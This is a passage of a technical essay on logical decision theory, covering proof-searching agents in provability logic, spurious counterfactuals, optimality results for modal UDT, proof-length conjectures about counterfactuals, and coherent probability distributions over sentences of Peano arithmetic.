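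So PA does prove A → □¬A, and with it A → U=0. If the agent took action 1, PA would prove that it didn't, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent therefore takes action 2.

The levels give the same result and identify the models responsible:

| Level | First search that succeeds | The agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 pays 10 | action 1 | 0 |
| 1 | action 2 pays 10 | action 2 | 5 |
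| 2 and above | action 2 pays 5 | action 2 | 5 |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, so A is equivalent to □⊥. Since ¬A is "provable" at that level, action 1 yields a payoff of 0 in every model where the agent takes it. No level has a payoff of 10. PA therefore refutes the best outcome, and a coherent distribution must give it probability zero.

If the agent instead takes action 1 without searching for anything, A becomes a tautology and □¬A becomes □⊥. This agent gets 10 if PA is consistent.

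A stronger proof system helps in this world. If the agent searches for proofs in PA plus Con_1, its searches leave out level 0. It then takes action 1 at level 0 as before, and again at level 1, where its first search succeeds because there is no lower level to check. At level 1, PA doesn't refute action 1, because the agent took that action at level 0, so the payoff is 10. The same thing happens at every higher level, so the agent does get 10. But Fallenstein points out that each stronger system has an analogous problem. If the world also uses provability in PA plus Con_1, the agent takes action 1 only at levels 0 and 1, gets 0 both times, and settles on action 2.

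### Replacing the agent or changing its action

We judge that the best-first agent does badly here by comparing it with a different agent. We could instead compare what it got with what the same agent would have got by acting otherwise. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls the first comparison physical, because it replaces the agent with another, and the second logical. The two comparisons can lead to opposite judgements, as a class of "evil" decision problems shows.

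For any decision theory T, there is a problem designed to make T fail. The argument comes from a LessWrong discussion, and Fallenstein put it into provability logic. Suppose there are two actions, and let B be a sentence that is true if T takes action 1 in this very problem. (The fixed-point theorem supplies B.) The agent gets the second-best outcome if its action matches T's, and the best outcome if it doesn't:

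U=best ↔ ¬(A ↔ B).

An agent that follows T gets the second-best outcome because its action always matches T's. An agent that always takes the other action gets the best outcome. T can be any decision theory, so every decision theory does worse than some other agent in some problem.

Slepnev's best-first agent satisfies the same equation in its own evil problem as in Newcomb's problem. PA proves A ↔ B, so "action 1 gets the best outcome" reduces to ¬A, and "action 2 gets the best outcome" reduces to A. The third search, for a proof that action 1 gets the second-best outcome, always succeeds. The agent therefore satisfies A ↔ (□¬A ∨ ¬□A) and takes action 1 if Con_2 is true. In Newcomb's problem this earned it a million dollars, but here it would have done better to be an agent that takes action 2.

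Under the logical comparison, this isn't a failure, because if the agent had taken action 2, B would also have been false and the two actions would still have matched. PA's conditionals give the same result, since PA proves that this agent gets the second-best outcome whichever action it takes. The agent chose as well as it could, and it misses the best outcome because of which agent it is.

A reader of Fallenstein's argument defended T even under the first comparison. To choose the other action deliberately, a rival must work out what T does, so it must use more computation than T. The reader found it unsurprising that such a rival wins, and noted that T could do as well if it were told the rival's decision. This seems right about a rival that reasons its way to the answer. An agent that always takes action 2 doesn't need that reasoning, but it only happens to suit this problem and would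 fail on another one just as simple.

### What stronger proof systems guarantee

No agent can be best on every problem, so Fallenstein's optimality result lets the proof system depend on the problem. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proved the first version with Fallenstein and Soares during a two-day visit to MIRI. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, they considered both comparisons on the first morning and chose the physical one because it looked easier to reason about.

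The result applies to provably extensional problems, in which PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This rules out worlds that reward an agent for the way it reaches its decision. The condition holds if the world's formulas mention the action only outside boxes, as in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem. It also holds for evil problems, because the sentence B stays the same when another agent takes T's place.

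For every provably extensional problem, there is a number n such that the best-first agent gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem if it searches for proofs in PA plus Con_n instead of PA.

The proof uses a true sentence φ that lists the outcome of each action. Such a list exists because the problem is extensional, so every agent that takes a given action receives the same outcome. PA plus φ proves, for each action, that taking it leads to the listed outcome. Let a be an action with the best outcome on the list. The agent's search ends at the latest when it reaches a and that outcome.

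A search might succeed earlier, perhaps because of a spurious proof. The agent would then take the action in that proof and, since PA plus φ is sound, get the outcome it derives. That outcome can't be better than the best one in the table, so it must be equally good.

This first version requires a different axiom φ for each problem, and φ more or less contains the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves instead that the best-first agent does at least as well as any decision theory T if the agent's proof system can prove which action T takes in the problem and what outcome T gets. A comment below the post describes how Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff removed the special axioms. The truth value of any sentence built only from boxes and connectives stops changing at some level, so PA plus Con_n proves or refutes the sentence when n is large enough. A strong enough consistency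 statement can therefore replace each φ. The comment reports that the result also holds for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

The number n depends on the problem, and no single n is enough for all problems. For example, if we keep the best-first agent's evil problem fixed but let the agent search for proofs in PA plus Con_2, its proof system can prove what the original agent does. This stronger agent takes action 2 from level 3 upwards and gets the best outcome. But it has its own evil problem, which defeats it.

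Fallenstein's example with the payoffs 10, 5 and 0 lies outside the theorem because its formulas mention the action inside a box. Fallenstein thought the example was probably not provably extensional but had not checked. We can confirm this by comparing an agent that always takes action 1 with an agent that takes action 1 if and only if PA is consistent. Both take action 1 at level 1, but the first gets 10 and the second gets 0. The second agent took action 2 at level 0, so at level 1 the model contains a "proof" that it doesn't take action 1. PA therefore can't prove that the same action always brings the same outcome.

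If PA is sound, though, the same action always brings the same outcome in this world. Everyone who actually takes action 1 gets 10, and everyone who takes action 2 gets 5. The problem is fair by any ordinary standard, and the only reason the theorem doesn't apply is that PA can't prove the problem is fair.

No theorem of this kind can cover other problems that mention the action inside a box. In one world, the agent gets the good outcome if PA proves that it takes action 1, and in another if PA proves that it takes action 2. An agent that always takes the right action succeeds in either world, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both. At level 0, every box is true in both worlds, so the theory takes the same action in both. PA proves only what holds at every level, including level 0, so in at least one world it can't prove that the agent takes the action that leads to the good outcome.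 A predictor that relies on proofs in PA is therefore harder to deal with than the predictor in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, which just matches what the agent does.

### Does the agent have enough information?

An agent might do badly because PA proves too little about its options. That would be excusable, and it would be useful to have a test for it. *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes one. An action leads to an outcome if PA proves "if the agent takes the action, it gets the outcome" and PA doesn't refute the action. Each action then falls under one of these cases:

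- PA doesn't refute the action and proves one outcome for it, so the action leads to that outcome.
- PA refutes the action. No model contains it, and nobody can say what it would have brought.
- PA doesn't refute the action but proves no outcome for it. The action has different outcomes in different models.

In the second and third cases, the definition returns no answer instead of a wrong one. For the program that always outputs Low, it gives no answer about what Med would have yielded, whereas a search for proofs alone would report a payoff of 3.

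A world is fully informative for an agent if each of the agent's actions leads to some outcome. The best-first agent is then optimal by the logical comparison, since it stops at the best outcome that any of its actions leads to. But this condition is slightly too strict. In the chocolate problem that rewards "yes", the best-first agent provably says yes, so PA refutes "no" and the world isn't fully informative. The agent still gets its chocolate, and it doesn't matter what "no" would have brought. Fallenstein therefore calls a world sufficiently informative if it is fully informative or if PA proves, for at least one action, that it brings the best outcome. In the second case, the agent always stops at a proof of the best outcome, and it gets that outcome if PA is sound.

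A world that isn't sufficiently informative is one that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. Fallenstein says that PA proves no outcome for either action here, so the agent falls back on its default, which may be the wrong action. Working through the levels gives a slightly different account:

| Level | First search that succeeds | The agent takes | Rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
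| 0 | action 1 is rewarded | action 1 | no |
| 1 | action 2 is rewarded | action 2 | no |
| 2 | action 1 is not rewarded | action 1 | yes |
| 3 and above | action 2 is not rewarded | action 2 | no |

The agent never uses its default. PA proves that action 2 goes unrewarded, because the agent takes action 2 only at levels where PA is consistent. PA proves no outcome for action 1, which is rewarded at level 2 but not at level 0. The agent acts on the only conditional it can prove and gets no reward. If it tried action 2 before action 1 in each round, PA would prove that action 1 is rewarded, and the agent would take it. Fallenstein's main point still holds after this correction. In the original order, no action provably brings the reward, so the world fails the test for being sufficiently informative, and the agent shouldn't be expected to do well except by luck.

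The test gives no such warning in the example with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0. PA proves that action 2 yields 5 and action 1 yields 0. It refutes neither action, since the agent really takes action 2 and takes action 1 at level 0. The world is fully informative, and the test counts the agent as optimal. Fallenstein takes the example seriously because this agent has a definite, non-spurious proof of a value that seems plainly wrong, whereas an agent that can't work out an action's outcome may have to guess.

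A reader proposed a broader definition that allows adding any true sentence φ of provability logic to PA as an axiom, provided that PA plus φ still doesn't refute the action. This could help in worlds where PA alone proves no outcome, but it doesn't help here. The agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent, so PA plus Con_1 already refutes that action, and the only outcome left for action 1 is still 0.

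### Does the shorter proof give the right consequence?

At a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length separates legitimate counterfactual consequences from spurious ones. According to the conjecture, if PA proves φ → ψ and the shortest proof is much shorter than any proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ, meaning that ψ would have been true if φ had been. For example, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I two-box", even for someone who one-boxes.

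Most participants thought the conjecture must be false, but they had trouble finding a counterexample and began calling it the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant left it informal on purpose. He didn't specify a proof system or define "much shorter", and nobody has a definition of a legitimate consequence. He also offered it only as a sufficient condition, so it doesn't have to cover every case.

Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample, which is close to Fallenstein's. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. With A for action 1, its rule amounts to

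A ↔ □(A → Con_1).

At level 0 the box is true, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. This makes the box false at every later level, and A is again equivalent to □⊥. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", but not "if the agent takes action 1, it doesn't get 0", which fails at level 0. Only the first statement has a proof, so its proof counts as the shorter one under any reasonable way of measuring length.

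*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* reaches the same conclusion without levels. Let T be PA plus the axiom that the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. T proves that PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would have yielded 0. T also proves that the agent's search succeeded, which means PA proves that action 1 yields 10 and therefore also proves that the agent takes it. It follows within T that PA, being consistent, can't prove that action 1 yields 0, so PA doesn't refute the added axiom. T therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. This means that PA refutes the axiom and proves that action 1 yields 0.

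By Garrabrant's criterion, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. One idea raised in the discussion of the conjecture is that this conditional may be right relative to what PA can prove, since PA doesn't prove its own consistency, while people who are confident that PA is consistent should accept a different one. The discussion also raised a difficulty with this idea. If PA only lacked information, it should prove nothing either way about the payoff, but it proves the wrong payoff, as if the agent's choice could make arithmetic inconsistent.

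The post attributes the problem to the direction of the proof, which goes from "the agent takes action 1" back to "its proof search succeeded", although the search produces the action. Causal decision theory prevents this inference by treating the action as independent of its causes, but there is no agreed way to do this in logic.

The counterexample also holds when both proofs exist. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs up to length n. PA can then prove both that action 1 yields 0 and that it yields 10, the second by running the agent and showing that it takes action 2. The proof of 0, the wrong value, is the shorter one, with a length of order log n. The proof of 10 must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1.

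### Reasoning from premises that contradict each other

A revised conjecture adds the facts we care about as axioms and accepts that the result is inconsistent. In *proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited*, which grew out of a conversation at a later workshop, d(φ) is the length of the shortest proof of φ from the chosen axioms. The value of φ is then

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

If φ takes 100 symbols to prove and ¬φ takes 9,900, the value of φ is 0.99. Inconsistent axioms prove every sentence, but some sentences take much longer to prove than others. If the shortest proof of a contradiction has length N, every value lies between 1/(N+2) and (N+1)/(N+2). The post's analogy is a mathematician who imagines that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Deriving a contradiction from that assumption takes a long proof, so the mathematician can say a good deal about such a world first, but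 very little about a world in which 1+1=3.

For Eisenstat's problem, the axioms are PA, Con_1 and "the agent takes action 1". A payoff of 10 follows almost immediately from the description of the world, while a payoff of 0 follows only because the axioms are inconsistent. Proving the inconsistency appears to require a proof of the second incompleteness theorem, so the value of "it gets 10" is near 1, which matches intuition. The revised conjecture generalises this to say that, with enough consistency statements among the axioms, the correct payoff for an action is the one with a high value. If PA can quickly prove that two payoffs are different, their values can't both be much above 2/3, so normally at most one payoff has a high value.

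An update to the post says that this version fails too. Eisenstat's second counterexample uses a statement X with no short proof or disproof, even with the soundness of PA added as an axiom. Action a gives a utility of 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false, and action b gives 5. The agent takes a if PA has a short proof that a gives 10, and otherwise takes b. It takes b, because a short proof that a gives 10 would yield a short proof of X.

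Now suppose that the agent takes a and that PA is sound. The agent takes a only if PA has a short proof that a yields 10, so a yields 10. This argument takes a few lines and works whether X is true or false. If X is false, a should yield 0, but showing that requires a disproof of X, which is long if it exists. The revised criterion therefore favours 10 in both cases.

A commenter at first accepted that answer, since it only reasons from the action to the mathematical facts that must have produced it, but then noticed that the same kind of reasoning had broken the original conjecture. An alternative is to replace every occurrence of the agent's source code in the world program with the chosen action and see what happens. This misses programs that aren't copies of the agent but whose actions depend on the same mathematical facts. Connecting the agent with those programs requires inferring something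 about the facts from the action. The commenter concluded that a little of this backward reasoning is necessary and kept the revised conjecture as the best candidate available.

*Counterfactual Induction* later tried to turn values based on proof length into a general method for assigning values to sentences, and found that these values can't always be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events happens. For every set of one, two or three of these events, the method's rules for combining values allow the statement that one of them happens to have a value of about 1/2. There are four such statements about sets of three events, and exactly three of them are true. Their probabilities must therefore add up to 3, but their values could add up to only about 2.

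## What probabilities can competing outcomes have?

An agent made of arithmetical sentences takes one action and gets one outcome, but people can still assign probabilities to the outcomes it doesn't get. Such a probability may express chance, as with a coin toss, or ignorance of arithmetic. The absent-minded driver problem involves both kinds.

If Con_4 is true, the agent adopts the plan "continue on heads, exit on tails", which gets the driver home only on heads-then-tails. Slepnev gives each pair of flips its own utility sentence, such as U12 for getting home on heads-then-tails. Here U12 is true and the other three are false. Arithmetic determines whether each sentence is true, but not which pair of flips the driver will see. With a fair coin, each pair has probability 1/4, so the driver gets home with probability 1/4.

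If the coin lands heads with probability b and the flips are independent, heads-then-tails has probability b(1−b), which is highest at b = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. A coin that always lands heads is useless because it makes the driver do the same thing twice. The figure of 1/4 comes from the coin flips, so someone who knew every truth of arithmetic would give the same figure.

The sentence U12 is true if Con_4 is true, but PA alone doesn't prove U12. Someone who doubts Con_4 is therefore unsure which plan the agent adopts, and may give U12 a probability below 1. Because U12 involves no coin flip, that probability reflects the person's ignorance, and it rises to 1 if they become certain of Con_4.

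### Probabilities for sentences of arithmetic

Ignorance of this kind has rules of its own. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, call an assignment P of numbers between 0 and 1 to sentences coherent with respect to PA if it meets three conditions:

1. P(φ) = 1 if φ is a theorem of PA.
2. P(φ) = 0 if φ is contradictory.
3. P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.

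The familiar rules of probability follow. If φ is a theorem, the third condition gives P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1. If PA proves φ → ψ, then φ ∧ ¬ψ has probability 0, so P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ), which is at most P(ψ). If PA proves that φ and ψ aren't both true, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) prove these rules for higher-order logic in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. They note that most of their theory works in any compact logic, where a set of sentences has a model whenever each of its finite subsets has one. First-order logic, the logic of PA, is compact.

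The logician Haim Gaifman showed in the 1960s that every coherent distribution P comes from a probability measure on the complete consistent extensions of PA. Each of these extensions is a consistent set of sentences that contains all of PA's theorems and, for every sentence φ, either φ or ¬φ. P(φ) is the probability that an extension drawn at random according to this measure contains φ.

Hutter and colleagues describe a way to build any such measure. The procedure lists all sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and starts with a total probability of 1. It divides this between φ₁ and ¬φ₁, then divides each share between φ₂ and ¬φ₂, and continues down the list. A branch gets probability 0 if its sentences contradict each other or PA. Otherwise the shares can be chosen freely. Every infinite path without a contradiction is a complete consistent extension of PA. The procedure is not an algorithm,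 because no program can always determine whether a branch is consistent.

By the completeness theorem, every extension has a model, so Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes a coherent distribution as uncertainty about which model of PA is the true system of natural numbers. This is narrower than what people usually mean by uncertainty in mathematics. In Yuan's example, most people would give each candidate for the 10^100th decimal digit of π a probability of about 1/10, but PA proves what the digit is, so every coherent distribution gives the right answer probability 1. For the same reason, no program can compute a coherent distribution, although some programs approach one in the limit.

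Uncertainty about arithmetic is possible only because first-order PA has non-standard models. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) sets out a version of Peano arithmetic in infinitary logic, which allows infinitely long formulas. Its axioms describe the standard numbers completely, and every arithmetical truth is a theorem. A distribution that gave probability 1 to all the theorems of that system would give every arithmetical statement a probability of either 0 or 1.

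A coherent distribution may still be dogmatic. It could put all its probability on a single extension, such as one containing the claim that PA is inconsistent. A regular distribution avoids this by giving positive probability to every sentence that PA doesn't refute. Hutter and colleagues call this property "strongly Cournot", after the principle that an event singled out in advance won't happen if its probability is zero. Under that principle, any sentence that might be true must have positive probability. This also matters in practice, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

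Regular distributions are easy to construct if computability doesn't matter. We can list all the sentences consistent with PA. For the i-th sentence, we choose a complete consistent extension of PA that contains it and give that extension probability 1/(i(i+1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. An extension chosen more than once gets the sum of its weights. Every sentence on the list then has at least the probability of the extension chosen for it.

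### Bounds from provable consequences

Suppose PA proves that the agent takes exactly one of its actions and gets exactly one outcome. Call u a provable consequence of action a, as before, if PA proves "if A=a then U=u". Each such conditional limits what a coherent distribution can say about the outcomes:

- P(U=u) is at least the total probability of the actions that have u as a provable consequence.
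- P(U=u) is at most 1 minus the total probability of the actions that have some other outcome as a provable consequence.

For the lower bound, let a and b be two actions that provably lead to u. Then PA proves "if A=a or A=b, then U=u". The probability of U=u is therefore at least that of "A=a or A=b", which is P(A=a) + P(A=b) because the agent can't take both. The same argument applied to U≠u gives the upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the actions for which PA proves no outcome.

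If PA proves that an action leads to two different outcomes, it refutes the action, and every coherent distribution gives the action probability 0. In the five-and-ten problem, PA refutes taking the ten if the agent's first guesses are 5 and 0, so P(A=10) and P(U=10) are both 0. Since a coherent distribution gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves, we can't tell from these probabilities that the agent made a mistake. Under a regular distribution, an action has probability 0 only if PA refutes it. So if the distribution is regular and PA is sound, every action of an agent with the chicken rule has positive probability.

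A numerical example shows the range of probabilities the bounds allow. Suppose an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. PA proves that action 1 has payoff 10 and action 2 has payoff 5. For action 3, PA proves only that the payoff is 0, 5 or 10.

| Payoff | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The three probabilities can't all be at the top of their ranges, because action 3 adds only 0.2 to their total. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.5, plus 0.2 times action 3's average payoff, so it lies between 6.5 and 8.5.

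Coherence implies no narrower bounds if each of the three payoffs for action 3 is consistent with PA. One can mix three extensions of PA with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the agent takes action 1 in the first, action 2 in the second, and action 3 with a payoff of 10 in the third. This coherent mixture gives the payoff of 10 its highest probability. Replacing the third extension with one in which action 3 has a payoff of 0 gives the payoff of 10 its lowest probability. If PA put no limit on action 3's payoff, the expected payoff would have no upper bound.

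### Exact values from levels

The bounds take the probabilities of the actions as given. For the agents in the earlier problems, one can calculate those probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers.

At level n, Con_n holds and Con_(n+1), which implies it, fails. The third condition of coherence therefore gives level n the probability

P(Con_n) − P(Con_(n+1)),

with P(Con_0) = 1 because Con_0 is a tautology. For example, if P(Con_1) = 0.99 and P(Con_2) = 0.97, then level 0 has probability 0.01, level 1 has 0.02, and the levels from 2 upwards, together with the models that have no level, share the remaining 0.97.

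The agents' action and utility sentences are equivalent to closed modal formulas, which contain connectives and boxes but no variables. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (Icard and Joosten, 2020) states that the truth of such a formula at a point in a model of provability logic depends only on the point's rank, which corresponds to the level. A sound theory like PA proves the formula exactly when it is true at every level. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) states a closely related fact, that GL and GL.3 prove the same closed formulas, although GL.3 proves more in general. GL.3 is GL with an extra axiom that forces the worlds of a model into a single line.

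The step from levels to probabilities is a deduction from these theorems and the rules of coherence, not a theorem of either paper. Suppose φ is equivalent to a closed modal formula whose truth value settles by level k. Then φ is equivalent to a finite statement about levels, which lists the levels below k where φ is true and adds Con_k if φ is true from level k onwards. The two sentences agree at every level, so PA proves them equivalent, and coherence gives them the same probability. Therefore

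P(φ) = the total probability of the levels below k where φ is true, plus P(Con_k) if φ settles as true.

The numbers P(Con_1) to P(Con_k) thus determine the probability that a coherent distribution assigns to every action and outcome of such an agent, whatever probabilities it assigns to other sentences of arithmetic.

A simpler bound follows when one knows where the valuation settles but hasn't worked out the levels below. Let u be the outcome from level k onwards, which is the actual outcome if Con_k is true. PA proves that Con_k implies U=u, so

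P(U=u) ≥ P(Con_k).

Since PA also proves that the outcomes exclude one another, the outcomes competing with u have total probability at most 1 − P(Con_k). The same holds for the agent's actual action and the actions it rejects. If the equations contain k distinct boxed sentences, the valuation settles by level k, so counting these sentences gives a bound.

### The earlier problems in numbers

In Newcomb's problem, the best-first agent two-boxes at level 1 and one-boxes at every other level. It gets $1,000 when it two-boxes, so

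P(U=$1,000) = P(Con_1) − P(Con_2).

If Con_1 has probability 0.99 and Con_2 has probability 0.97, the $1,000 outcome has probability 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02. The million has probability 0.98, and the expected payoff is $980,020. The simpler upper bound on the probability of the $1,000 outcome is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. The extra 0.01 is the probability of level 0, where the agent gets the million anyway.

In the chocolate problem that rewards "no", the agent says yes only at level 0. The sentence "the agent gets chocolate" is equivalent to Con_1, so its probability is P(Con_1), which is 0.99 with the same numbers. When "yes" earns the chocolate, PA proves that the agent gets it, so the probability is 1. The agent does get the chocolate in both cases, and the probabilities differ only because one proof needs an assumption that PA doesn't prove.

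The same calculation works for the other agents whose behaviour stands in a table of levels:

| Agent and problem | The rejected action | Levels where the agent takes it | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, chicken rule, one-boxing checked first | two-box | 1 | 0.02 |
| Newcomb, chicken rule, two-boxing checked first | two-box | 0 | 0.01 |
| Two banknotes, first guesses of 20 | take the five | 1 | 0.02 |
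| Two banknotes, first guesses of 5 and 0 | take the ten | none | 0 |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperate | 0 and 1 | 0.03 |

For PrudentBot the rejected action has probability exactly 1 − P(Con_2), so the simpler bound can't be improved in general. The two agents with the chicken rule face the same boxes and both actually one-box, yet two-boxing is twice as probable for one of them. The probability of a rejected action therefore depends on where the action comes in the agent's order of checks, not on how bad the action is.

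An agent with the chicken rule and n actions takes each action at one of the levels below n. If every action has a provable payoff, each rejected action has exactly the probability of its own level, and the rejected actions together have probability at most 1 − P(Con_n). The best action has the probability of its own level plus that of all levels from n upwards.

A competing outcome can also be better than the actual one. In the world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't, the agent that tries action 1 first gets the reward only at level 2. The reward therefore has probability P(Con_2) − P(Con_3), even though the agent never actually receives it. By contrast, the payoff of 10 in Fallenstein's example has probability 0.

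For the driver, one can now put chance and ignorance together. Suppose the agent lists its plans in the order "always continue", "continue on heads", "continue on tails" and "never continue". It adopts these plans at levels 0 to 3, and it returns to "continue on heads" from level 4 onwards. The driver can't get home at levels 0 and 3, and at every other level his plan works for one of the four pairs of flips. If the flips are independent of arithmetic, his probability of getting home is

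1/4 × (P(Con_1) − P(Con_3) + P(Con_4)).

If the four consistency statements have probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.955, this is 0.24625. Full confidence in Con_4 would raise it to 1/4, and no further knowledge of arithmetic could raise it above that.

### Trust in consistency

Any probability the rejected actions have comes from doubt about a consistency statement. If the valuation settles by level k, raising P(Con_k) from 0.97 to 0.999 lowers their maximum probability from 0.03 to 0.001. Greater trust in the axioms behind the agent's reasoning therefore leaves less probability for anything the agent doesn't do.

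In Newcomb's problem, the probability of two-boxing depends on which consistency statement one trusts. Yuan points out that learning that PA is consistent removes all the models in which it is inconsistent. This removes level 0, where the best-first agent one-boxes, so the probability of two-boxing rises from 0.02 to 0.02/0.99, or about 0.0202. Learning Con_2 also removes level 1, and the probability of two-boxing drops to 0.

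Coherence doesn't require any trust. For any non-increasing sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, some coherent distribution assigns those probabilities to Con_1, Con_2, Con_3 and so on, because we can give each level any weight. For example, if P(Con_1) = 0.99 and P(Con_2) = 0.01, the distribution gives two-boxing a probability of 0.98, even though the agent really one-boxes. The bound still holds, but it only limits the probability of two-boxing to 0.99.

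Every level has models, so a regular distribution gives every level a positive probability, and P(Con_n) strictly decreases as n grows, but not to 0. Let PA+ω be PA with all the statements Con_1, Con_2, Con_3 and so on as extra axioms. If PA is sound, it doesn't refute "PA+ω is consistent", so this sentence has a positive probability. The sentence implies every Con_n, so P(Con_n) is never below that probability.

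A coherent distribution can't raise P(Con_1) by searching for contradictions and finding none. If PA is consistent, then for every particular number n, PA proves that n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction. Each of these facts has probability 1 from the start, so conditioning on a million of them doesn't change P(Con_1). Hutter and colleagues prove more generally that checking instances one by one brings the probability of a universal statement up to 1 only if its initial probability is positive and equals the limit of the probabilities of ever longer conjunctions of instances.

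The requirement about limits is called the Gaifman condition. A coherent distribution that satisfies it must have P(Con_1) = 1, because Con_1 is the statement that no number codes a proof of a contradiction, and each instance of that statement already has probability 1. The same argument applies to Con_2 and all the later consistency statements, if they are true. The rejected actions of every modal agent then have probability 0, so the distribution isn't regular. Hutter and colleagues give a general example of this conflict, in which some probability is assigned to a model with objects that no term of the language names. Non-standard numbers are such objects.

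*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies the limiting case in which there is no uncertainty about arithmetic. In 1982, Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed a framework that adds empirical predicates to the language of arithmetic and gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. The framework suits problems in which chance is the only source of uncertainty. One could add a predicate for "the nth flip lands heads", and the driver would have a probability of exactly 1/4 of getting home.

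But no formula of arithmetic can define such a distribution. Mercier and colleagues prove this from Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. If a formula defined the probabilities, another formula could pick out the arithmetical sentences with probability 1, and these are exactly the true ones. The paper then defines probabilities through provability instead of truth. This makes some distributions definable in arithmetic, but none of them computable.

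Any distribution that is coherent with respect to PA+ω gives probability 1 to every consistency statement Con_n and probability 0 to every action that a modal agent rejects. It can still give other sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't have to give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth.

Giving the agent a stronger proof system doesn't reduce the probability of the rejected action to 0. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, the agent with the chicken rule uses PA plus Con_n and checks one-boxing first. Its searches ignore the levels below n, so it one-boxes from level 0 to level n, two-boxes at level n+1, and one-boxes at every higher level. The probability of two-boxing is P(Con_(n+1)) − P(Con_(n+2)), which is never 0 under a regular distribution. But since the probabilities of all the levels add up to at most 1, this difference is as small as one likes for large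 enough n.

### Agents that the levels don't describe

The exact formula applies only if finitely many modal equations describe the agent and its world and leave no sentence undetermined. A payoff can easily violate this condition. The theory "PA, and the level is 2" is consistent and contains enough arithmetic for the first incompleteness theorem, so there is a sentence R that it neither proves nor refutes. R can therefore be true in one model at level 2 and false in another. If an action's payoff depends on R, the level no longer determines the payoff.

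The example with three actions can arise in this way. Suppose an agent with the chicken rule checks actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order, values an action at 0 if it has no provable payoff, and breaks ties in favour of the lower number. Let P(Con_1) = 0.9, P(Con_2) = 0.6 and P(Con_3) = 0.4. The agent takes action 2 at level 1, with probability 0.3, and action 3 at level 2, with probability 0.2. It takes action 1 at level 0 and from level 3 onwards, with total probability 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. If the payoff of action 3 depends on sentences that stay open at level 2, the levels fix the probabilities of the actions but not those of the payoffs. The ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 6.5 to 8.5 are then the narrowest that coherence can give.

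Some agents take a definite action that doesn't appear at any level. Barasz and colleagues mention "PA+ω is consistent" as a sentence that PA plus Con_n can't decide for any n. If PA is sound, an agent that cooperates exactly when this sentence is true does cooperate, but at every level the sentence is false and the agent defects. Someone who worked through the levels would see the valuation settle immediately on the wrong action, and confidence in any particular Con_n wouldn't correct the mistake. The probability that this agent cooperates is the probability that PA+ω is consistent.

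Agents that a computer can run fall outside the result for the opposite reason. An agent that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length finishes after a finite computation, which PA can reproduce. PA therefore proves which action the agent takes and refutes all the others. Every coherent distribution gives the actual action probability 1 and the others 0, whatever probability it assigns to Con_1. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation, because people often need to judge what a program will do before they have had time to run it.

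## How can an agent assign probabilities before the proofs are found?

A coherent distribution can be unsure what an oracle agent does, but it gives probability 0 to every action that a computable agent rejects. Calculating the expected payoffs of those actions would then require dividing by zero. A computable agent that weighs its actions by probability therefore needs a distribution that is not fully coherent. The distribution should reflect the easy theorems about actions and payoffs, but not the enormous proof that consists of running the agent to the end.

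### A uniform prior over truth assignments

Fallenstein proposed a distribution of this kind in 2012 as a concrete stand-in for Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine". Slepnev's oracle agent gives up when PA proves no payoff for some action, and Fallenstein wanted an agent that could still act in that case. The motivating example was an AI deciding whether to rewrite its own code, because such an AI would often lack the theorem it needs.

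The construction has two limits, N and M:

1. Take all sentences of PA with fewer than N symbols, and consider every way of marking each of them true or false, including the absurd ways.
2. Discard each assignment that one of the first M theorems of PA refutes. (A single long sentence can describe an assignment, so a theorem can be the negation of that description.)
3. Give the remaining assignments equal weight. P(φ) is the fraction of them that mark φ true.

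Fallenstein set N to 3↑↑↑3, a tower of powers 3^3^3^… containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and M to a far larger number of the same type. Nobody could carry out the calculation, but it is finite and a short program describes it.

The agent then follows this rule:

1. If some action has probability 0, take it.
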